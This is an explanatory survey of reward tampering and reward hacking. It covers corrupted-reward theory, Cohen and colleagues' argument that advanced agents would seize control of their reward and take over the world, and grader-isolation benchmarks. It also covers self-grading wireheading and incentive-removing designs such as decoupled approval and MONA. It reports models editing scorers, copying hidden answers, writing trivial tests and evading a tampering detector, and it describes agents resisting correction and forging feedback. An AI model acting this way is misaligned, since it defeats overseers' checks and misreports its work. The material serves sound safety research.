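| World | Shower, true reward | Baking, true reward | False signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Shower |
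| B | 1 | 0 | Baking |

The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it earns 30 in world A and 70 in world B. Whatever it does, the two totals add up to 100, while a robot that knew which world it was in would earn 100 in either. The first robot's regret is therefore at least 50 in one of the worlds. The worst possible policy has a regret of 100.

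The general proof uses the same idea. For every world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. If the agent has to allow for every possible reward function and every possible corruption, then no policy's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues say that this result is not surprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore add assumptions that make the problem easier: only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Even under these assumptions, they construct cases where the average regret is nearly the worst possible. With ten risky states, the agent loses 0.9 per step out of a possible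 1, because it settles in the state with the lowest true reward and avoids the best state, which appears to be the worst.

This happens to an agent that maximises observed reward. It also happens to one that tries to maximise the true reward and treats observed rewards only as evidence of it, when that agent can learn about the shower only by standing in it. The result changes if the agent can learn a state's reward without being in that state, for example from a person who describes the shower while the robot is in the kitchen.

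### From the message to the takeover

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent facing this kind of uncertainty would choose to tamper. Their idealised agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning it cannot separate the reward from what the reward is supposed to report.

Michael Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary magic box in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which the reward is the number the camera sees. Both fit perfectly.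 If the agent then puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward becomes the number on the paper, and only the proximal model still fits.

The argument has six premises.

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to work out early on what counts as success in each. Critics reply that an agent trained with reward may not care about reward at all, and Cohen accepts that a trained policy may manage some narrow tasks without such reasoning. The premise is more convincing for an agent that has to discover new goals as it works.

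2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of testing its hypotheses. Cohen concedes that this need not be true, having designed an agent that violates it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, mentions another exception, a proposal by Thornley that deliberately gives agents incomplete preferences, so that they don't maximise any single quantity. Cohen's claim is that ordinary progress will produce rational planners unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it.

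3. The agent doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start. Chess is a counterexample, as Cohen says. "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a model that includes the Earth and a computer that judges the game, so a chess agent wouldn't bother to test the alternative. An agent that works in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model costs it little extra. One of the hosts suggested showing the agent false numbers in training and telling it that they don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would then need only a small addition, such as "unless someone presses the cancel button". Many such additions might make it too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this. The premise is probably the least certain of the six, because it depends on how a particular learning method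 weighs simple explanations against complicated ones.

4. Testing is cheap. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, a test costs one step's work, and the agent gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being right. If it is right, the agent can get 1 per step from then on. The expected gain from the test is 0.045 at a γ of 0.9, 0.495 at 0.99 and 4.995 at 0.999, against a cost of 0.5, so only the most far-sighted of these agents should run it. Cohen agrees that the premise fails for a sufficiently short-sighted agent. It also fails if people would notice the paper and switch the agent off.

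5. With enough freedom of action, the agent could secure its reward for good, which Cohen takes to mean taking over the world. The hosts asked why it wouldn't simply edit its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the agent would also have to stop them from intervening. It would go on to guard against ever smaller risks, such as a comet, because it has no reason to save resources for anything else. The hosts also objected that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and thinks that confining the agent together with its operator could make it impossible.

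6. An advanced agent would probably beat people who tried to stop it, if winning were possible. The hosts suggested that other advanced agents could defend us. Cohen replied that those agents would have the same motive to tamper, so the first one could offer them all maximum reward in exchange for not interfering. That reply assumes the defenders also satisfy the other premises, and a deliberately short-sighted defender might turn the offer down.

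Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The philosopher Gallow, whose work Clark discusses, raises a more general doubt, arguing that an agent with randomly chosen desires has only a bias toward certain choices, and that we shouldn't give better than even odds that it will promote its own survival. This argument has less force against Cohen and colleagues because their agent's desires are not random. It maximises a long sum of future rewards, which a shutdown would end. But Clark also concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. Predicting what a particular system will do would require estimates of r, m, k and the chance of being caught.

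The takeover requires all six premises, but an agent can tamper with its reward without satisfying any of them. A Q-learning agent can learn to tamper by accident. Like the rats at the lever, it doesn't need a theory of where the reward comes from.

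## Computing the reward out of the agent's reach

Where the scoring program runs partly determines how long an agent must prepare before it can tamper with the reward. If the program sits in a folder that the agent can edit, preparation may take a single step, but if it runs on another machine, the agent has to break into that machine first. Developers face this choice whenever they build a grader for a language model, because many models can now run commands, edit files and search the web.

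### The parts of a grader

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of grader. For a maths question, an answer checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. For a programming task, a test suite runs the model's code. Where no program can check the work, a judging model reads the task and the response, then judges the response either as a whole or one requirement at a time. In the second case, if the task is to write a three-item list that names Paris but avoids the word "travel", a list that breaks one of these three requirements still gets a reward of 2/3. Developers also use reward models, which are networks trained on people's comparisons of responses.

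| Grader | Source of the number | What an agent with tools may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Comparison with a reference answer | The reference answer, on disk or online |
| Test suite | Tests that run the agent's code | The tests, the program that runs them, the report of results |
| Reward model | Network trained on human comparisons | The text that it scores |
| Judging model | Language model with instructions | The text that it reads, including any instructions hidden there |

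Dash and colleagues say that a model can't directly manipulate checkers and tests. That is true if the model only returns text to a checker that runs elsewhere, but not if the agent's code runs in the same place as the tests.

An agent can also earn a false reward without changing anything. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models searching the web for answers to the tests they were taking. Blocking one site that hosted many of these tests lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Copying an answer is reward hacking but not tampering, since the reward function and its inputs stay intact. Preventing it requires isolation that limits what the agent can read as well as what it can write.

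### A scorer inside the workspace

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens when an agent can reach the program that scores it. The agents had to improve a machine-learning program that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of a text. Each run gave the agent a fresh workspace, a folder containing the training program, the data and the scoring program. An agent could cheat by changing the scoring program or by using the test data in training. To detect false scores, Atinafu and Cohen compared the score the agent could see with one from a reference program. Whenever they protected the scorer, they ran the reference program from a clean copy outside the workspace.

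They tried four levels of protection against a scripted attacker that always attempted both kinds of cheating.

| Protection | Changing the scorer succeeds | Using test data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean scorer outside the workspace | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

These results follow almost directly from the design, but they confirm that each barrier blocks only one way of cheating. The runs with ordinary agents, which were told only to improve the score, are more informative. These agents tried to change the scoring program in half of their runs and never opened the test data during training. Using a clean scorer cut successful cheating from 50% to zero but made the median run 25–31% longer. For a control agent that edited nothing, full protection added only about 2% to the run time.

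The 50% figure is a poor guide to current models. Atinafu and Cohen used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small and old, and counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt. They also split the runs evenly between two agent designs, so the figure may reflect the designs more than the models.

### What hardening achieves

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer tasks. The agents built data pipelines, searched logs, sped up programs and reconstructed damaged records, and each kind of task had six steps. A grader outside the agent's sandbox (the closed environment where its commands run) recomputed the answers on hidden data. A separate program searched each run's logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

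As is common practice, the standard environment kept some of the grader's files near the agent's own. One task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two commands. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the effect of the environment matters more now than the ranking. Thaman hardened the environment by hiding files, protecting the scoring code, rejecting malformed output, verifying each step and randomising intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' main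 rates, presumably because the two figures cover different runs. Used alone, stricter scoring boundaries cut exploits by 41.5% and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%, so no single measure was enough.

Models cheated more often when the tasks were harder to solve honestly, even though the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. A typical honest solution took 23 commands on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the originals. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The second increase is too small to be reliable alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. This fits the incentive to tamper, since an agent that expects less reward from honest work has more to gain from a shortcut. A grader that seems safe on easy tasks may therefore still be exploited when the tasks get harder.

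In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for gaps in a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, by trying to get the highest score without solving any of the tasks. It may use only the information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten popular benchmarks it audited.

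It reported 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. Three concern what the agent can reach: an environment it shares with the scorer, answers that come with the test, and excessive permissions. Three concern what the scorer accepts: submitted data that it runs as code, text containing instructions for a judging model, and reports that the agent can alter. The other two are weak text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger, because many affect only one task while a shared environment can expose every task.

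Another coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack searched again and found new ones, so the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on these four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though exploits that BenchJack didn't find may remain. The other benchmarks had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these need a redesign.

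An agent told to find exploits will find more of them than an agent trying to do the task, although a model in training may also find some by accident over many thousands of runs.

These three studies suggest letting the agent work in its own sandbox and starting the scorer only after the agent has finished. A separate process copies out the submission and scores it with code the agent hasn't altered. The agent can write only to its own files. It can read the task and perhaps some sample tests, but not the reference answers, the hidden tests or the grader's notes. If the submission is a program, the scorer runs it in another sandbox on hidden inputs and compares the outputs outside, so the program never reports its own result. The agent loses some useful feedback because it can't run the hidden tests as it works.

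### Agents that grade themselves

At the other extreme, the agent supplies its own reward, so it can tamper with that reward without any preparation time. Africa and Ting (2026) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that such an agent does best by giving itself the maximum reward at every discount factor γ, as long as honest work earns less than the maximum.

Africa and Ting then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds per run on three tasks: sentiment, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. They compared three conditions.

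- Control: an external score sets the reward, and the model gives no grade.
- Honest: the model grades its own answer, but the external score still sets the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's grade is the reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. When Llama's grade set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

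Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. More than half of the inflation was overconfidence that appeared even when the grade didn't affect reward, and linking the grade to reward added about 0.37. Summaries are hard to judge, and the external score used ROUGE, which only measures overlap with a reference text. For sentiment, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the honest one. Mistral still reached 0.75 accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and the exploit together.

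Removing the link between the self-grade and the reward takes away the immediate incentive to inflate the grade, but it doesn't make the grade accurate. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might still inflate it to influence people's decisions about the model.

Dash and colleagues found a related problem when one network both wrote responses and checked them against a checklist. Every training update changed the checker along with the writer, and the checker drifted toward approving almost everything. By step 400, the model's score on IFEval, a rule-based test of following instructions, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Training with a separate checker raised the score by up to 11.1 points. A separate, fixed checker puts the textbook's boundary between agent and reward into practice, because the model can then raise its reward only by writing responses that the checker already scores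 highly.

A fixed judge can still be fooled. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school maths questions, judge their own answers without a reference, and train on the verdicts. Zhou limited the models' reasoning to keep their accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a smaller sample, the original, unchanged judge accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, compared with 65% of the old ones. Protecting the judge's code would not prevent this, because the answers themselves had become more convincing. Even a panel of judges from three model families, which had to agree unanimously, accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

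Having the judge write down its own answer before using the model's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so this share can't exceed the judge's own error rate. The method therefore works best on problems the judge can solve.

### Rewarding agreement

A model can also use agreement among its own answers as a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a maths model answer each question 32 times and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers, and at its peak its accuracy had roughly doubled. On the largest of three sets of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to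 end its responses with almost the same answer whatever the question, which produces perfect agreement and so the maximum reward.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) saw the same rise and fall with five rewards based on how much a model's answers agree or how confident it is. Even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to reward hacking.

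Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size with a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers. Suppose the agent gives one of them with probability p, answers three times per update and rewards the majority. The average push toward that answer is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is zero at p = 0.5, rises until p is about 0.79 and then shrinks. Each problem alone would settle on whichever answer it favored at the start. But problems share parts of the network. With N problems, the part specific to each one gets only 1/N of the training, while a part that shifts all answers the same way gets training from every problem. As long as most problems are still undecided, with the favored answer below 0.79, a small shared shift reinforces itself. More problems take longer to settle, which gives the shift more time to grow. Ding estimates that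 collapse begins at about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F)),

where δ is the shift's initial size, λ is its influence on each problem, F is the initial push and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest possible push. If δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, for illustration, the limit is about 660 problems when the agent starts out giving its favored answers 60% of the time, and about 3,400 when it starts at 70%. In a small network, removing the shared part prevented collapse entirely, although the theory's predictions of which runs would collapse were poorly calibrated.

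Self-generated rewards sometimes work. In a study by He and colleagues, models trained on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value, which is hard to find but easy to check. The models checked their own solutions and kept improving. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small model that judged its own work did nearly as well as it did with larger judges. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that success depended on how much relevant material a model had seen before reinforcement learning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

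### A measurement the agent never sees

In the runs that collapsed, the reward kept rising as the answers got worse. The researchers noticed the decline because they also had correct answers that they had not used in training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of such answers to decide when to stop training.

*SeekJudge* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer, scoring every training run with both a reward model and a rule-based check. With a reward model called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the reward model but only 5.1 according to the rules, leaving 25.0 points unconfirmed. With SeekJudge, it rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points respectively, leaving 4.2 unconfirmed.

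Detecting a large gap takes few labelled answers. With 100, a designer can estimate an accuracy of 20% to within about 8 points, which is more than enough to show that a judge's figure of 94% is wrong. Estimating an accuracy near 50% to within 2 points takes about 2,500.

The extra measurement should differ in kind from the grader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a stronger judge rechecked models trained with weaker judges. The stronger judge exposed severe reward hacking when the training judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, but its scores rose along with the reward when the training judges reasoned. This is encouraging, but Zhou's results show that different judges can accept the same wrong answers. Changing the test conditions can expose more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that scored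 100% on 47 tasks, but 68.1% in a cleaned sandbox with no tools.

The developer also has to keep this measurement out of training. If the developer penalises every disagreement between the grader and the hidden check, the check becomes part of the reward. Using the same check to pick the best of many trained models has a weaker version of this effect, so the developer needs fresh questions for the final test.

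### How long isolation can hold

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider isolating or encrypting the reward function. They don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most of them. Suppose honest work earns half the maximum reward at each step and future reward is not discounted. A barrier that takes 100 steps to break then removes the incentive to tamper on a 200-step task, but not on a 2,000-step one. A more capable agent can work on longer tasks and needs fewer steps to break the barrier, so a fixed barrier deters it less. Thaman likewise expects diminishing returns from hardening unless evaluators keep improving it.

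Isolation also can't block the submission itself, because a test suite has to run the agent's code and a judge has to read its text. Zhou's models did all their damage through this permitted channel. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one model family, weaker judges were hacked faster, so a judge may need replacing as the agent improves.

Isolation is still worth having because, unlike designs meant to remove the motive to tamper, it requires no knowledge of what the agent wants. It also makes tampering take longer to prepare, which gives people more chances to notice. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, the system blocked and logged every attempt by the scripted attacker to read the test data. Isolation is especially useful for an agent that learns from reward without planning for it, because training can't strengthen an exploit that has never worked.

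## Designing agents with no motive to tamper

Isolating the reward program makes tampering take longer but leaves the agent with the same reason to try. A designer can instead change what the agent maximises, so that tampering gains it nothing however capable it becomes. Everitt and colleagues examine several such designs in their paper on reward tampering and work out what each one assumes. Other researchers had proposed most of these designs earlier. The designs are mostly theoretical, but researchers have trained neural networks with two related methods, decoupled approval and MONA.

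### Judging the future by today's reward function

Let Sₜ be the state at step t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that step. A standard agent choosing an action at step k maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + ... + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last step. The agent can raise this sum by changing the later settings. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into the problem in 2007 while designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the agent score every imagined future with the settings it has now:

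R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + ... + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In their rocks-and-diamonds grid, the faulty starting settings give 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. A standard agent flips the diamond setting to 1, so that one rock and one diamond earn it 2 per step. An agent that maximises the second sum gains nothing by flipping the setting, because it still scores objects with the starting settings. Under those settings, a rock and a diamond together give 0, while a rock alone gives 1.

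The user can also correct the settings, and the agent's response depends on what it assumes about its own later behaviour. After a correction, it will clear away the rocks and fetch diamonds. An agent that foresees this expects to end up with a diamond in the goal area, which is worth −1 under its present settings. It therefore avoids the user and leaves the settings alone, so that its later self will keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent's only possible motive for influencing the reward function is to preserve it.

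The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would always follow its present settings, although it will switch to new ones whenever the user changes them. It expects neither loss nor gain from a correction, so it neither avoids the user nor tampers with the settings. In the grid, the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. But it has no reason to seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it might keep collecting rocks.

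An agent that ignores future corrections can waste effort, for example by spending many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then just as many pushing them out. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two versions to the designer, who must decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They cite earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

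Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states without regard to later settings. The first assumption fails if other people can read the agent's code, because the agent may then want to rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The version that foresees corrections also assumes that the settings carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change them just to learn from the user's reaction.

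### Treating the true reward as unknown

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. A direct-learning agent can, because it tries to maximise the intended reward itself:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θ*) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θ*) + ... + R(Sₘ; Θ*).

Here Θ* stands for what the user really wants. The agent doesn't know Θ*, so it averages over the possibilities and treats what people say and do as evidence. A well-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The agent can't tamper with Θ*, because Θ* is not a setting stored in a program.

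Suppose the agent has time to collect either 10 rocks or 5 diamonds. It thinks the user is equally likely to want either, and each wanted object is worth 1. If it collects rocks without asking, it expects a total of 5. If it first asks a user whose answers are right 90% of the time, it expects 9 after the answer "rocks" and 4.5 after "diamonds", an average of 6.75, so it should ask. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct-learning agent that trusts the user also goes to the user as soon as it can. Under assumptions similar to those for the current-reward-function agents, Everitt and colleagues show that a direct-learning agent's only possible motive for influencing the user's data is to make the data more informative.

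That motive can still cause harm. A user who always answered correctly would raise the expected total from 6.75 to 7.5, so the agent would give up as many as 0.75 objects to get a more reliable answer. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

The design also depends heavily on the beliefs the designer builds in. The agent needs a prior, which gives the initial probability of each possible Θ*, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each message if a particular Θ* is true. It can't learn the likelihood from experience, because it never observes the true reward and so can't check how often the messages are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the likelihood by assuming that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't describe messages the agent has tampered with.

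Suppose the agent can forge a note that reads "rocks". If its likelihood accounts for who wrote the note, the agent learns nothing from the note and still expects 5. If its likelihood treats every note as the user's, the agent will be 90% sure of rocks after reading its own forgery and will expect 9. An agent that foresees this change of belief and scores its plans accordingly will forge the note instead of asking. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes direct wireheading from this failure, in which an agent shifts the evidence toward goals that are easier to satisfy. A wrong likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

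Training on human preferences can reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand, even when the agent has no motive to distort the feedback. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model's better answers also tend to contain the unwanted behaviour. People who prefer those answers then reward the behaviour along with the quality. According to the paper, the model need not know it is in training.

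### Using the reward function a safe policy would have produced

The designer of a counterfactual agent specifies a fixed safe policy, meant to have little influence on the user, instead of a likelihood. The agent scores real states with the reward function that would have existed if it had followed the safe policy from the start. Changing the settings of the real reward function gains the agent nothing, because those settings don't determine its score.

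For the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues suggest a safe policy of walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has explored the grid and learned how the user responds can predict that, had it followed this policy, the user would have set the program to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its only possible motive for influencing the real reward function is to learn more about the hypothetical one.

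To make this prediction, the agent needs to know what causes the user to update the reward function, and those causes must work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. The prediction may also require a lot of computation. A more basic weakness is that the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. If the user sees the agent scratching the floor and adds a penalty for scratches, the agent may disregard the penalty, because it would never have scratched anything if it had followed the safe policy and stayed beside the user.

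Everitt and colleagues suggest guarding against such failures by having a learning agent ignore future changes to its *learning process*, just as the correctable agent ignores future changes to its reward function. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

### Rewards that fake observations can't raise

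Protecting the reward function doesn't protect its inputs. In the second version of the grid, the agent can tape fake diamonds to its view, and a reward function that takes only the latest view as input will count them.

A history-based reward function takes as input every observation and action so far, so the reward can depend on how the agent came to see a diamond. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem. It rewards the agent for as long as the history matches that policy. In the grid, it rewards only an agent that takes one step up, then moves right, then stops. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success achieved in many different ways, and that is much harder to write. A history-based function also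 can't punish an agent that has already replaced it, so the designer has to combine it with one of the methods that protect the function itself.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes calculating the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. His example is a small world with three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but not r, and scores 1 whenever its action matches r. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, v takes the previous value of r, and the new s follows a fixed rule 99% of the time. The agent can also replace its observations with any values, which gives it a simple delusion box.

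The agent first learns these rules, then chooses actions that its model predicts will match r. While it watches s, it always knows the next r. If it covers its view, it has to rely on the rule, and after 100 unseen steps there is only a 37% chance that s has never broken the rule. The agent's guesses get closer to coin tosses, which score 0.5 on average, so it leaves its view uncovered.

Hibbard shows this by example but doesn't prove it in general. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe it, though it would gain nothing from false observations either. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in whatever model it learns, and it may fail.

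Everitt and colleagues also point out that retraining can change how an agent's model represents beliefs. If one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would reward the opposite behaviour after retraining. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its model, while one that ignores future changes to its model does not. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

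In the grid with fake diamonds, belief-based rewards can work because the agent starts with a clear view and can get it back by trying to add a fifth fake, which removes all the fakes. A model trained to predict observations therefore predicts better if it tracks where the real diamonds are. If no observation could ever reveal the real diamonds, the model would not need to represent them to predict what the agent sees.

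### Decoupled approval

The designs so far assume an agent that maximises whatever objective its designer writes down. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies tampering in trained neural networks, using a simulated 3D world with no protected reward channel. The world stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

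*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this world to test agents that learn from approval. A supervisor rates each action by its long-term consequences, and the agent prefers actions with higher ratings, with γ set to 0. This alone doesn't stop an action from falsifying its own rating. The supervisor could prevent that by rating every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait each time. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent takes one and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

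Suppose the agent can either work, which has a true rating of 1, or tamper, which has a true rating of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It currently chooses each half the time.

| Action rated | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With ordinary approval, tampering gets a higher rating than work. Tampering inflates both ratings equally when approval is decoupled, so work is still rated higher by 1 and the agent learns to work.

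Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to a rating regardless of which action the agent asked about. For policy-gradient methods, the average training update is the same as it would be without corruption. For Q-learning, the differences between entries converge to the differences between true ratings if the program corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. Without that correction, the program can converge on tampering.

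The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of those same actions only. In the example, if tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, the average rating would be 5 for tampering and 1 for work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works when such actions are rare enough. If the agent in this example tampered less than 10% of the time, tampering's average rating would be below 1, and the agent would learn to tamper less.

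In Uesato and colleagues' main experiment, small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
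| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a protected reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidents. Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. Agents using it gathered apples normally and tampered only when their route passed a block. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

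Penalizing the agent when a detector caught it tampering did not reduce the tampering. The detector had caught every episode with tampering when Uesato and colleagues tested it on a separate standard agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues took the approval ratings from a network they had already trained on the true rewards, so the ratings reflected an almost perfect understanding of the task. Each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that the agent never took, which may be harder than judging the ones it did.

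### MONA

Approval agents seldom went out of their way to tamper because they didn't plan ahead. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", relies on this effect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action only on

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. This amounts to setting γ to 0, so tampering that takes even one step to prepare can't pay. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but no incentive to control any later ones. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

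With a perfect overseer, the approval is the highest expected return available from the next state. MONA then chooses the action with the highest r + γV*(s′), which is optimal. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The MONA agent scored lower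 on its own tests than the ordinary agent did, but higher on good hidden tests.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. By construction, the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

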